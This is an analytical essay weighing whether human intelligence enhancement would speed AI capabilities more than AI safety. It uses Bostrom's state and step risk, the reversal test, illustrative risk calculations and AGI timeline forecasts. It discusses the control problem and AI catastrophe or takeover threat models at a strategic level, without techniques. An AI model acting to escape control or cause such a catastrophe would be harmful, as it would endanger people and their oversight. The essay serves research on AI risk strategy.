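A state risk lasts for as long as people remain in a dangerous condition. Each year that rival countries keep nuclear weapons brings another chance of nuclear war, and each year on Earth brings another chance of an asteroid strike. A step risk comes from making a transition and need not depend much on how long the transition takes. Bostrom's example was crossing a minefield, where running doesn't reduce the danger. He thought that creating superintelligence might be a step risk if machines improved very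 quickly once they approached human ability.

If machine AI arrives sooner, total state risk falls, because people spend fewer years exposed to dangers that a superintelligence could remove. But step risk may rise, because there is less time to prepare. Bostrom judged the state risk of his own time to be so low that a ten-year delay would add very little, while ten more years of preparation might help a great deal. He therefore saw the acceleration as a drawback and needed another reason to favour enhancement.

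### Why the lost years might not matter

He reasoned that more capable people would use the remaining time better and be better able to deal with machine AI when it arrived. Whether that makes up for having less time depends on what they are preparing for.

Bostrom imagined a future weapon that would give every later war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The best preparation would be for countries to give up war before anyone invented the weapon, much as the members of the European Union did after centuries of fighting one another. Learning to do this takes experience, and higher intelligence might not speed it up much. In that case, he wrote, enhancement would merely "burn the fuse faster" by bringing the weapon sooner.

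He thought the control problem was different. It requires foresight and theory, and nobody can practise on an intelligence explosion beforehand. The number of years might therefore matter less than two other things:

1. How much progress people have made on the control problem by the time superintelligence arrives.
2. How able the people are who must then apply the best solutions and improvise whatever is missing.

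Enhancement clearly helps with the second. The first is harder to judge, because enhancement shortens the time available. But if AI arrives early only because people are thinking faster, they may also have thought faster about how to control it. Suppose people would otherwise have spent 40 years working on both building AI and controlling it. If abler people do the same work in 37.5 years, AI arrives two and a half years sooner, but they have developed the same ideas about control by then.

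The argument so far makes enhancement neutral for progress on control. Bostrom gave two reasons to expect a benefit. First, control research may depend on exceptional ability even more than building AI does, though other writers dispute this. Second, seeing why the control problem matters takes foresight, so more capable people and societies would be more likely to prioritize it.

This argument is reasonable for the thinking that preparation requires but much weaker for the rest, as Bostrom partly recognised. He limited his conclusion to challenges that call for foresight and abstract reasoning, and excluded those that people meet by adapting to experience or by building institutions over several generations. But preparing for machine AI may also require a good deal of adaptation and institution-building. Elsewhere in the chapter, he hoped that a later arrival of machine AI would allow more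 time for violence to decline and for countries to learn to coordinate, which would make it easier to avoid a race to build AI. If such a race is the main danger, abler researchers could finish the theory of control on schedule, but the treaty that would give them time to use it could still be years away.

Experience may also be more useful than he assumed. If AI improves gradually, researchers can study the failures of weaker systems before building stronger ones, and some of those failures may take years to appear.

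### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how these effects compare. Suppose machine AI would arrive in 40 years without enhancement and in 37.5 years with it, which is a generous estimate for genetic selection. Suppose also that the state risk, the chance of some other existential catastrophe, is 0.1% a year until machine AI arrives, and that the step risk of building AI is 20%, which more capable builders would reduce to 18%.

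On these assumptions, the best reason to want enhancement is that it makes the people building machine AI more capable, which removes 2 percentage points of step risk. Getting machine AI 2.5 years sooner avoids only about 0.25 points of state risk.

Lost preparation could still cancel both gains if it added about 2.25 percentage points to the step risk. A stricter calculation gives about 2.2, because avoiding an earlier catastrophe helps only if people then survive the arrival of AI. Over 2.5 lost years, either figure is about 0.9 points per year.

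Plausible views fall on either side of that figure. Someone who thinks 40 years of preparation would steadily cut the step risk from 50% to 20% should favour enhancement, because each year is then worth 0.75 points. Someone who thinks a further decade would halve a 20% risk should oppose it, because each year is then worth 1 point. But if half of the second person's preparation is thinking that would speed up along with everything else, the loss is only 0.5 points a year, and they should favour enhancement too. Bostrom's argument about compressed progress therefore matters a good deal to the result.

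If only a few people are enhanced, AI might arrive just six weeks sooner, and its builders would be only slightly more capable on average. If both effects shrink in proportion, the reduction in step risk falls to about a tenth of a point, but the break-even value of a year's preparation stays at about 0.9. Enhancement would be good or bad under the same conditions as before, but it would matter much less. The effects might not shrink together, though, because a few exceptional people in charge of the leading project could make it much safer without noticeably speeding up the field.

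### If the other dangers are larger

The example assumes that state risk is low. *Superintelligence 27*, a March 2015 summary for the same reading group as *SRG 4*, includes Kenzi Amodei's challenge to that assumption, based on the "Great Filter".

Astronomers can detect roughly 10²² stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading through space from any of them. Some step between a star forming and a civilisation spreading must therefore be extremely hard. Humanity may already have passed it, for instance if life very rarely begins. If the hard step is still ahead, something usually stops civilisations at about our stage or later. Amodei pointed out that the cause is probably not the kind of AI Bostrom feared, because a machine that killed its makers and then colonised space would be as visible as its makers would have been if they had done so themselves. Her argument is a reason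 to think AI is less dangerous relative to other threats, including those nobody has thought of yet.

If the state risk were 1% a year, arriving 2.5 years sooner would avoid about 2.5 percentage points of risk, slightly more than the benefit from more capable builders. But the chance of a catastrophe in the 40 years before AI arrived would then be about one in three, which is a very gloomy view. Participants in the discussion found gaps in the Great Filter argument for a high state risk. An AI could destroy a civilisation without colonising anything. One participant also thought the known risks, even taken together, were not deadly enough to explain much of the silence, which suggests that the hard step is behind us. The Great Filter is at most a reason to be less confident that state risk is low.

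Enhancement might also raise the state risk. Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, an unsympathetic article, reports that the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu worry that smarter people would make cheaper nuclear bombs and more potent biological weapons. In the example, enhanced people do research for 12.5 years before AI arrives. If their inventions doubled the state risk during that time, they would add 1.25 points to the total risk, five times as much as the earlier arrival saves. Enhancement would still reduce the total risk, but by only about 1 point.

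The article quotes another philosopher, Elizabeth Fenton, who observed that the argument seems to recommend stopping scientific progress, though Persson and Savulescu do not go that far. They also considered the objection that enough cognitive enhancement might by itself make people moral enough not to misuse what they invent. Bostrom's view is more moderate than that objection, because he relied on more capable people to see dangers and solve hard problems, which they could do without being any kinder.

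### People alive now and people still to come

Whether enhancement was worth having also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom made his argument from what he called the impersonal perspective, in which everyone counts equally, whenever they live, and bringing people into existence has great value if their lives are worth living. From this perspective, an existential catastrophe is far worse than a delay of a few years, because it could prevent all later generations from existing.

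The person-affecting perspective counts only those who already exist or who will exist whatever people decide. In its simplest form, it counts only people now alive. They have a much stronger reason to hurry because, as *Superintelligence 27* notes, they are likely to die within the next century unless advanced technology saves them. For them, ordinary death is like a large state risk. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year, which is more than seven times the risk of catastrophe in the example. If a well-made superintelligence could prevent nearly all of these deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions more of them.

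The table compares the two views, and also shows the effect of a higher state risk. All the results are in percentage points.

| Who counts, and the yearly state risk | Gain from arriving 2.5 years sooner | Gain from abler builders | Added step risk per lost year that would cancel both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All future people, 0.1% | 0.25 | 2 | 0.9 |
| All future people, 1% | 2.5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Only people now alive, 0.1% | 2.1 | 2 | 1.5 |

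Someone who thinks a year of preparation is worth 1 point would therefore oppose enhancement for the sake of future generations but favour it for the sake of people now alive. The third row probably understates the difference, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older. But someone who is already 80 would hardly be better off if machine AI arrived in 37.5 years rather than 40, and would prefer a faster route than one that starts with embryos.

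*Superintelligence 27* adds, however, that once some other technology gives people a reasonable chance of living much longer, they have more to lose from a catastrophe and less reason to accept risks for the sake of speed. Enhanced people might develop such a technology. If they did, those who care only about people now alive would come to share more of the impersonal view's caution about AI.

### The reversal test

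In 2006, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, a way to check whether opposition to enhancement is merely a preference for things as they are. Anyone who thinks raising some quantity would be bad should ask whether lowering it would be good. If they think both changes would be bad, they should explain why the present level happens to be best.

tsvibt applies it to intelligence and existential risk in three steps. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk. It is not very plausible that the present level is the safest possible. So raising intelligence would probably reduce the risk. He jokingly calls this a proof, then says that of course it isn't one.

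Removing lead from petrol may already have brought AI somewhat closer, so someone who opposes enhancement because it would speed up AI should explain why they don't regret this change for the same reason. They can fairly reply that lead harms children in many other ways, so nobody would bring it back even if doing so made AI safer. But then they accept that the effect on AI is only one consideration among several.

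A better reply is that the present level may be special because institutions have adapted to it. Safety rules, courts, arms treaties and the secrecy around weapons developed among people of roughly today's ability. Many of them work partly because few people can do the most dangerous things. If the number of people who could design a pathogen rose tenfold, the old controls might fail. If people became much less able, they might not manage to run power stations or enforce treaties. A change in either direction could therefore increase the risk, and this would not be a remarkable coincidence.

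This reply is a better argument for slow change than for no change. Institutions coped with the Flynn effect, although that may not have been a real rise in ability. If institutions can adapt to a new level of ability, the extra risk is temporary. But even a temporary risk may settle the question, because the first enhanced generation might build machine AI before anyone has had time to adapt.

tsvibt has a partial answer to this. If enhancement is widely available, he argues, it also strengthens the majority who want to restrain reckless people, and helps them to regulate better. He recognises that it could do the opposite if only a small group had access, since the group might use it to evade the rules. Early access would probably be narrow.

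The first step of the test is also open to doubt. A slightly less able humanity might have developed computers more slowly and had another generation to build international institutions before dealing with AI. Someone who thinks institutions are the main problem could accept that this would have been better, odd as it sounds. tsvibt would reply that if a society reliably turns intelligence into danger, its critics should try to find out why and fix it, which he thinks will also take a lot of brainpower. Even if he is right, the fix has to come before the danger, and the reversal test can't show whether it would.

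### What it meant for money and effort

In the *SRG 4* discussion of 2014, one participant proposed studying how efficiently money could speed up methods such as iterated embryo selection. The participant thought extremely able people might solve the problem of existential risk if humanity lasted long enough for them to grow up. Even so, the participant was "pretty sure" that none of the scarce money then going to AI risk should move to enhancement, but added that this could change if growing academic support brought in much more.

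Another participant cautioned that smarter people can also come up with more dangerous ideas. This person also thought another contribution to the relevant biology would add little, because the field already had plenty of money from farmers who want to clone and modify animals and scientists who want to change genes without waiting for mice to breed. Public opinion might be the bigger obstacle. Many groups would denounce whoever funded embryo selection, so it might be wise to find a funder who was hard to criticise.

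These were individuals' opinions, and the reading group as a whole reached no conclusion about funding. But the case for putting control research first was sound at the time. So few people worked on the problem that one more researcher made a noticeable difference, and the work could begin that year. Money spent on enhancing embryos would help with control only if AI arrived after the children grew up, and in that case ordinary researchers would also have had longer to work on the problem.

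Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, expected enhancement to do harm on balance, largely because he accepted Yudkowsky's argument that faster economic growth makes AI more dangerous. He also pointed out that smarter people are not necessarily more rational. Pocket's *the case for radically enhancing humanity*, an essay in favour of considering such measures, called proposals for cognitive or moral enhancement quite speculative but reported that they were beginning to gain support among people who study existential risk.

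In a Washington Post interview excerpted in Afflictor's *Our Progress Might Also Be Different If We Were Smarter*, Bostrom said that human enhancement should not be judged solely by how it might influence the development of AI. A government can put iodine in salt to make children healthier without having a view about superintelligence. The effect on AI matters more to a donor whose only aim is to reduce the risk from machines, and in 2014 that donor had good reason to fund research on controlling AI first.

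## Would enhanced people speed AI development more than AI safety?

Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, while safety research makes them safe to build and use. Bostrom thought that exceptional ability might help safety research more. If it helps capabilities research more, enhancing people's intelligence could leave the world less prepared for machine AI than it would otherwise have been.

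Suppose that without enhancement, machine AI is 40 years away and adequate safety work would take 44, so AI arrives four years too early. Now suppose enhanced people start work in year 25 and speed up both fields by a factor of 1.2, the generous estimate for genetic selection. The remaining 15 years of capabilities work take 12.5 years, so AI arrives in year 37.5. The remaining 19 years of safety work take almost 16, so safety work is finished in about year 41, still more than three years after AI arrives.

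Safety researchers would have to do 19 years of work in less than 12.5 years to finish first, which means working more than 1.52 times as fast. However much capabilities research sped up, the speed-up factor for safety research would have to be about 27% larger.

| Speed-up of capabilities research | Year AI arrives | Speed-up that safety research needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 39.7 | 1.29 |
| 1.11 | 38.5 | 1.41 |
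| 1.2 | 37.5 | 1.52 |

Enhancement could also make AI arrive before safety work is finished, when that work would otherwise have been done in time. If safety work would take 38 years and enhancement did not speed it up, AI would arrive half a year before the work was done. Speeding up safety work by a factor of just over 1.04 would prevent this, so the harm occurs only if safety work would otherwise have finished shortly before AI arrived and enhancement barely speeds it up.

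Nobody knows how long safety work will take, but suppose any time from 30 to 70 years is equally likely. Without enhancement, safety work has a 25% chance of being ready by year 40, and equal speed-ups leave that chance unchanged. If capabilities research speeds up by a factor of 1.2 and safety research by only 1.1, the chance falls to 22%. If safety research speeds up by 1.4 instead, it rises to 31%. On these assumptions, even quite uneven gains change the chance by only a few percentage points.

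AI safety and AI development overlap. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that much alignment work, though well-intentioned, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. For instance, a method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell. If work by more able safety researchers raised the capabilities speed-up from 1.2 to 1.25, AI would arrive in year 37, and safety research would need a speed-up of more than 1.58.

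Somebody must also build the safe machine, which probably requires many of the same technical advances as building an unsafe one. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists among its objections to enhancement that a careful project would probably still lose to a careless one, and that speeding both up equally would only make it lose sooner. Equal speed-ups indeed don't change who wins, which is a reason to speed up the careful project more than the careless one, or to stop the careless one by other means.

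### Foresight and narrow targets

In his essay in favour of enhancement, tsvibt gives two reasons why it might help AI safety more than AI development. One is that fewer courses of action lead to good outcomes than to bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon must know where to cut, what to do next and how to care for the patient afterwards. Similarly, piling up nuclear material that melts down is easier than building a working reactor. He thinks it is also much easier to make an AI that wreaks havoc than one that benefits people, so safety needs more ideas and therefore more brainpower.

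This is a good reason to expect safety to take longer, but a weak reason to expect enhancement to speed it up more than AI development. If people have ideas 1.2 times as fast, a project that needs a thousand ideas and one that needs two thousand both go 1.2 times as fast. In the race, safety already takes 44 years instead of 40 because it is harder. A machine that can do research is also a narrow target, since most possible programs do nothing useful.

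His other reason is stronger because it concerns how people do the research. Capabilities researchers can work by trial and error. If a failed attempt at a superintelligence kills everyone, safety researchers can't learn from it, so they must understand the problem beforehand. Bostrom argues for foresight on the same grounds, and tsvibt writes that on such problems "you can't let reality do your thinking for you".

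In the most favourable estimate for genetic selection, effective research labour rises by 63%. In the formula that combined compute and labour, with an exponent of 0.4 on labour, this speeds up capabilities research by a factor of about 1.2. Safety research would speed up by the full factor of 1.63 and win the race if it depended only on thinking, but it would lose if it depended on computers as much as capabilities research does. The break-even exponent on labour is about 0.86, so safety research would have to depend almost entirely on people to win. Some of it does, such as mathematical work on what a safe agent would be, but safety researchers also need computers to train models, test them and examine their internal workings.

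### Feedback and shared work

*HIA and X-risk part 2*, from January 2026, contains the most detailed case that enhancement would help capabilities research more than safety research. In it, tsvibt, who still favours enhancement, looks for reasons that might change his mind, and says some of those he found give him "real pause". But three months later, in *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026), he asked scientists with relevant projects to get in touch if they needed funding.

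One objection is that capabilities researchers get better feedback than safety researchers. They can see what their partly working systems do badly and improve them. tsvibt thinks most of the important alignment problems will appear only in actual AGI, so experiments on today's systems reveal little about them. Safety researchers may not even know which questions to ask.

Ideas about capabilities also combine more easily than ideas about alignment. A new training method may work with many existing designs and datasets, so one success gives other researchers plenty to try. Progress in alignment more often means discovering that some kind of solution cannot work, which is useful but gives fewer people something to build on. Enhancement would speed up neighbouring fields too, and their advances, such as faster chips, better algorithms and discoveries about the brain, are more likely to help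 someone build a mind of some kind than a safe one.

tsvibt also thinks that alignment is harder to divide among many people. He compares it to an unsolved question in computer science, P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Mathematicians have proved that whole families of methods cannot settle the question. Someone who doesn't know those results will probably waste their time on a method that is bound to fail. Similarly, an alignment researcher may have to understand most of the known obstacles before contributing anything, and researchers who work side by side will often duplicate one another's efforts.

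The objection about feedback and the argument from foresight both assume that experiments on weaker systems reveal little about stronger ones. If that is true, safety research needs exceptional thinkers, but they have no good way to find out when they are wrong. If experiments on weaker systems do reveal a lot, safety researchers get useful feedback and can divide the experiments among themselves, but their field depends less on foresight. It would be inconsistent to use the assumption to argue that safety research needs exceptional thinkers but ignore it when asking whether they would make progress.

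The difficulty of dividing the work limits the gains from adding researchers more than the gains from making them more capable. When each idea depends on the one before, a second researcher can do little until the first has finished. A researcher who reaches each idea sooner speeds up the whole sequence.

### Pay, status and career choice

Enhanced people can speed up safety research only if some of them choose to work on it. Capabilities research pays well, carries prestige and leads to popular products, and each success attracts more money. Safety research mostly benefits the public, often much later, and tsvibt argues that society does little to reward such work. He points out that large-scale capabilities research has grown rapidly despite loud warnings about its dangers. Enhanced children who grow up with the same warnings and salaries might well choose capabilities research too.

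Companies might also deliberately recruit enhanced people. The first families to use enhancement might not be typical. tsvibt suggests that parents who ignore the reasons for caution about a new reproductive technology may be unusually optimistic about technology, overconfident and hostile to regulation, and that they may pass on those attitudes to their children.

The evidence on where very able people work is thin. The study of people from the top 1 in 10,000 can't show how many would choose AI safety now, because they reached 38 when the field barely existed. tsvibt believes there is far more exploratory capabilities research than alignment research, but gives no numbers. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, has wondered what keeps philosophers from working on alignment. He suggests that if the cause is cultural or structural, fixing it might do more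 good than working on the philosophical problems. If that is the cause, more able philosophers would not necessarily help, because they might stay away for the same reasons.

But a large imbalance between the fields does not mean enhancement would make things worse. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 people work on capabilities and 100 on safety, and that 1,000 enhanced people then join them.

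| Newcomers who choose safety | Growth in capabilities staff | Growth in safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49% | 20% |
| 5% | 48% | 50% |
| 10% | 45% | 100% |

If newcomers divide between the two fields in about the same proportions as existing researchers, both fields grow by nearly the same percentage. Capabilities research grows faster only if enhanced people are less likely than present researchers to choose safety. Because safety is so small in this example, persuading one newcomer in ten to join it would double its size. Career advice and funding for safety jobs are therefore also valuable, since without those jobs the extra talent would have to go elsewhere.

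tsvibt argues for enhancement that is open to everyone, and rules out limiting it to people who promise to work on AI safety as largely infeasible and ethically fraught. A promise made by parents also would not bind their child as an adult.

Reckless early users may have less influence than he fears, because many supporters of enhancement are worried about AI. According to tsvibt, many leaders in AI safety consider enhancement a crucial second or third priority, after stopping AI and trying to solve alignment. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, invites potential funders and scientists to contribute. Supporters who are worried about AI could shape the clinics, schools and public discussion around the first enhanced children, though probably less than the children's parents would.

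### Would abler people notice the danger?

More intelligent people might also slow capabilities research by refusing to do it. tsvibt argues that most people who lead AI companies don't want to die, so they would stop if they understood that what they were building would kill them. Understanding this depends partly on intelligence. Someone who has been comfortable with exponential growth since childhood can tell from the first thousand cases of an epidemic how frightened to be, while most people can't until the hospitals fill up. He thinks a sufficiently able researcher would find the danger of AGI similarly vivid.

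He adds that capabilities researchers can now dismiss critics as people who don't understand the technology. This would be harder if thousands of people who were plainly cleverer and better informed were calling it lethal. Capabilities work might then lose some respectability, even if enhancement also produced many recruits for AI companies.

Such reluctance would help safety research a lot in the race. If safety research speeds up by a factor of 1.2, it finishes first as long as enhancement slows capabilities research by a little over 5%. Safety research would then not need to use talent any better than capabilities research does.

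However, intelligence does little to stop people believing what suits them. *Against the smarts fetish*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites research finding that the size of myside bias, the habit of judging evidence in favour of one's existing opinions, "shows very little relation to intelligence". tsvibt accepts that very able people can talk themselves into false beliefs, especially when their income depends on them. He replies that this is harder when a danger seems near and concrete, and that understanding a danger makes it seem that way. For example, you would pull your arm away from a needle that had just been in an HIV-positive patient because you know how infection works, even though you can't see the virus. But AI researchers don't agree about whether AGI would be lethal in the way that people agree about how HIV spreads. If the danger is less certain than tsvibt thinks,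 very able people could understand all the arguments and reasonably carry on developing AI.

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues the opposite. The commenter supposes that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 and observes that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Ten years earlier, one could have said that they had never thought about it, but that explanation no longer holds. The commenter concludes that strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter and act on them, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. More intelligence might then create harder strategic problems without making anyone better at solving them.

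The figure of 11 million is probably too high. It assumes a world average of 100, but tsvibt pointed out that test designers set that average using people in rich, healthy countries. The commenter asked AI models to redo the estimate and got answers from about 1 million to 7.5 million. tsvibt had already warned that some national averages may come from unrepresentative schools. None of these numbers is therefore very reliable, but the objection is about as strong with any of them.

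A more serious weakness is that it doesn't compare very able people with everyone else. Almost nobody of any ability works on AI risk. If 1,000 people worked on it and half of them had an IQ above 145, the commenter's own figure would imply that about one in 22,000 very able people worked on it, compared with one in 16 million other people. Almost all very able people would still be ignoring the problem, but a very able person would be about 700 times as likely as anyone else to work on it. The 1,000 people and the even split are invented, and the real ratio could be much lower, but we can't work it out from the commenter's observation.

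The commenter's "most salient crux" was probably what strategic competence would look like after enhancement. tsvibt tentatively grouped it with several other rare abilities, such as solving deep philosophical problems, understanding people very unlike oneself, and organising large groups. He thought each requires high intelligence together with other traits that nobody has identified. In his view, greater intelligence lets people with those traits achieve much more, and can partly make up for a lack of them, but only if the person works very hard and has the right ideas as a guide.

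### Intelligence without wisdom

If tsvibt's answer is right, the effect of enhancement depends on how the other traits, such as wisdom, are distributed. Suppose they are unrelated to IQ, and one very able person in a thousand has them. If the number of very able people rises by 63%, so does the number who also have these traits. Safety research would then have 63% more suitable people, the same increase as any other field that needs high intelligence. A shortage of people with these traits would keep the safety field small, but it would not make enhancement speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

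Enhancement would speed up AI development more than AI safety if enhanced people could not do part of the safety research any faster. tsvibt lists several traits that he thinks alignment needs more than ordinary technical work does, including patience, humility about one's own reasoning, the habit of looking for ways a system could fail, and a willingness to drop interesting questions that don't help. Suppose half the remaining safety work is judgement of this kind and takes as long as ever. To speed up the whole by a factor of 1.52, researchers would have to do the other half more than three times as fast. If judgement were two-thirds of the work, they could not reach 1.52 even if they did everything else instantly.

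tsvibt illustrates a broader worry with a three-year-old. A child who suddenly gained both the strength and the self-control of an adult would do little damage, but one who gained only the strength would be a disaster. People already pursue dangerous technology competently and unwisely, so on this view it would be reckless to raise the competence alone. One reader called this the strongest argument against enhancement, because clinics would probably aim at whatever IQ tests measure. There is no comparable test of wisdom, and the reader thought it would take far too long to collect enough data to select for it.

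In his favourable essay, tsvibt replies that judgement is also a difficult mental task, and that even good values depend on understanding the world. The reader had suggested that wisdom might be easier to teach than other mental abilities, and tsvibt similarly said that the spread of better ideas, plus some extra intelligence, could make people wiser. This seems right, but it leaves open whether the teaching would keep up with the gains in intelligence. An enhanced 25-year-old could be an excellent programmer but would still have had only 25 years to learn from mistakes.

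As a more direct remedy, a commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* suggested that a charity paying for enhancement could require recipients to accept a moral improvement too, such as more empathy or weaker biases. The commenter admitted that somebody would have to decide what counts as improvement, and that this might be paternalistic. Selecting for empathy also requires a way to measure it. For now, upbringing and education look like the better hope, and tsvibt concludes that the ideas and institutions around enhanced children would matter a great deal.

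People with doubts about wisdom don't always reject enhancement. A questioner on the Effective Altruism Forum understood Dai's preferred plan to be pausing AI development while enhancing human intelligence, which would give people time to become wiser as well as smarter.

### A few geniuses or many abler people

tsvibt thinks safety research benefits most from more *extremely* able people, while capabilities research can also use large numbers who are merely very bright. A bright engineer can run one more experiment or speed up one more piece of software. The same person may contribute nothing to a theoretical problem that has defeated everyone so far. Two forms of enhancement could therefore have opposite effects.

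Suppose that progress in capabilities depends on compute and the number of people with an IQ above 130, combined using the earlier formula. Suppose also that progress in safety is proportional to the number of people with an IQ above 160 and doesn't depend on compute. These assumptions are deliberately extreme. In the table, each enhancement takes effect in year 25, and the middle two columns show how much it multiplies the number of people above each IQ threshold.

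| Who gains | Above 130 | Above 160 | Year AI arrives | Year safety is ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person in 1,000 gains 30 points | 1.02 | 1.72 | 39.9 | 36.1 |
| Everyone gains 3 points | 1.58 | 2.28 | 37.5 | 33.3 |
| Everyone below 140 gains 5 points | 2.10 | 1.00 | 36.1 | 44 |

Large gains for a few people hardly affect capabilities but add greatly to the small number who can help with safety. Gains that don't extend to the top of the ability range speed up capabilities but add little to safety, nearly doubling AI's lead. Stimulants might have this effect if they help weaker problem-solvers and hinder stronger ones, as the knapsack trial found. The usual plan in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* is to produce many people who are very good at difficult problems, which is closer to the first case.

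A small gain for everyone also favours safety here, because shifting the whole bell curve upward increases the number of people above a very high score by a larger proportion than the number above lower scores. So tsvibt's distinction is a reason to worry only about modest enhancements that do not raise the intelligence of the ablest people.

This result depends on uncertain assumptions, though. If safety work is so hard to divide that adding people speeds it up no more than it speeds up capabilities work, AI arrives first in all three rows. Thirty extra points might also make a researcher far better than the average person who already scores above 160, or hardly better at all, and we can't tell which by counting researchers.

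Broad gains in intelligence may help in ways that don't depend on research talent. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on work by the economist Garett Jones, who found that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well the country does. The essay attributes this difference to intelligent people benefiting those around them. If so, a slightly more intelligent population might run better institutions and be quicker to demand safe AI. But richer countries also have better schools and nutrition, which raise test scores, so national wealth probably explains some of the relationship.

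The essay also argues that power comes more from authority and trust than from cleverness. A few brilliant safety researchers could solve the technical problem and still have to persuade companies to use the solution, and they might also be wrong. tsvibt worries that the first highly enhanced people could form a close community and share one another's mistakes, and that they and everyone else would trust their judgement too much. If they decided that AGI was safe to build, few people would feel qualified to disagree.

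## Does the claim still matter if machine AI arrives first?

A child born in 2027 will turn 25 in 2052, and an exceptional one might start research at 20, in 2047.

Forecasters disagree about whether machine AI will exist by then, partly because they are predicting different things. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked forecasters with unusually good records and AI experts when AGI would exist. Metaculus has two questions about general AI, and the criteria for one are much easier to meet. MIRI polled its own researchers in autumn 2023 and reported the results in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*.

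| Forecast | What has to exist | Median date | Age of a child born in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" (July 2026) | One system that passes a Turing test, does well on language and school maths tests, and learns an old video game | August 2028 | 1 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system (July 2026) | One system that passes a long Turing test, answers expert questions, writes code and assembles a model car | October 2032 | 5 |
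| MIRI researchers (2023) | AGI, as defined in a Metaculus question | About 2032 | 5 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (2026) | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 | 20 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2026) | The same | 2050 | 23 |

The institute's dates apply only if AGI arrives this century. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, so the two answers together imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by then. On that view, a child born in 2027 would probably start work before AGI arrived. But the institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

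People who extrapolate from recent trends tend to expect AI much sooner. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, or grows six- to eightfold a year. Nobody can safely assume this trend will continue until 2052, but it would not have to last nearly that long to make enhancement too late.

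### What abler people add as AI does more of the research

The acceleration claim assumes that people supply most of the ideas for each new AI system, which is becoming less true. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did the work with a person supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is not an independent measurement.

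Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because even if Claude had done its 26% of the work instantly and people had done the rest at their old speed, the work overall would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast.

How much enhancing human ability would still speed up AI development depends on whether people and AI can do each other's work. If they are fully interchangeable and AI does 26% of all research labour, the most favourable estimate for genetic selection, a 63% rise in human research labour, would speed up AI development by about 17%, compared with just over 20% if people did all the work. The gain would fall to 12% if AI did half the work and to 2.5% if it did nine-tenths.

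The result is different if some steps still need a person. Suppose a project would take people ten months, and AI can do nine months of that work in a week, but people still have to spend the last month choosing what to test and judging the results. The project now takes about 37 days. Someone who works 1.2 times as fast would finish in 32 days, which is nearly 16% faster, even though AI does nine-tenths of the work. Human ability keeps most of its value until AI can do the last month's work too, after which it adds no speed.

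Anthropic's figure rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, and a child born in 2027 won't turn 25 until 2052. It would be surprising if AI development continued freely until then and still needed people for its hardest steps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites independent experts whose median dates for AI automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

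The value claim may hold up slightly better. People could keep deciding whether to build a system, and when to stop, long after they no longer help design it, and more capable people might decide more wisely. But the people who will make those decisions in the 2030s have already been born, so selecting embryos now cannot make them more capable.

### Replies to the timing objection

tsvibt grants most of the timing objection and disputes how confident anyone should be in it. In *New cause area*, his March 2026 proposal that effective altruists fund enhancement, he says it doesn't make sense to be more than 80% sure that AGI will arrive within 15 years. One of his reasons is that present systems may owe much of their skill to copying what people have already worked out, and may still lack the ability to form good new concepts. Claude's growing share of research at Anthropic is some evidence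 against this, although leading a well-defined project is not the same as finding an idea that nobody has had.

Speeding up enhancement has some value even to somebody who thinks machine AI will probably arrive soon, as long as it might take a long time. Suppose enhanced people would find a way to make the world safe from AGI in 50 years, and extra money now would let them do it in 40. The benefit is the chance that AGI would otherwise have arrived between 40 and 50 years from now.

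| Chance of AGI each year | No AGI after 40 years | No AGI after 50 years | Gain from the earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44.6% | 36.4% | 8.2 points |
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1 point |

A 10% chance each year adds up to about 79% within 15 years, close to the limit of what tsvibt considers reasonable. His own estimate of the benefit on fairly aggressive timelines is also about a percentage point, and he admits that some of the background assumptions are rather questionable.

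The most questionable assumption is that enhanced people would succeed. If their chance of success were one in ten, every figure in the last column would be a tenth as large. The yearly chance of AGI may also rise as more of AI development is automated, which would make AGI less likely to first arrive in the later decades.

Acceleration also reduces the benefit, but only modestly in this example. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and enhanced people raise that to 6% during the 15 years they need to find a solution. Starting ten years sooner would then gain 4.4 points instead of 5.2. But if they never found a solution, starting sooner would only add danger.

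Another reply is that some methods might work in adults. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, lists an analysis arguing that adults might become significantly more intelligent by editing the genes in their own brains, and some speculation about implants. If either method worked by 2040, it would have an effect twelve years before a child born in 2027 turned 25.

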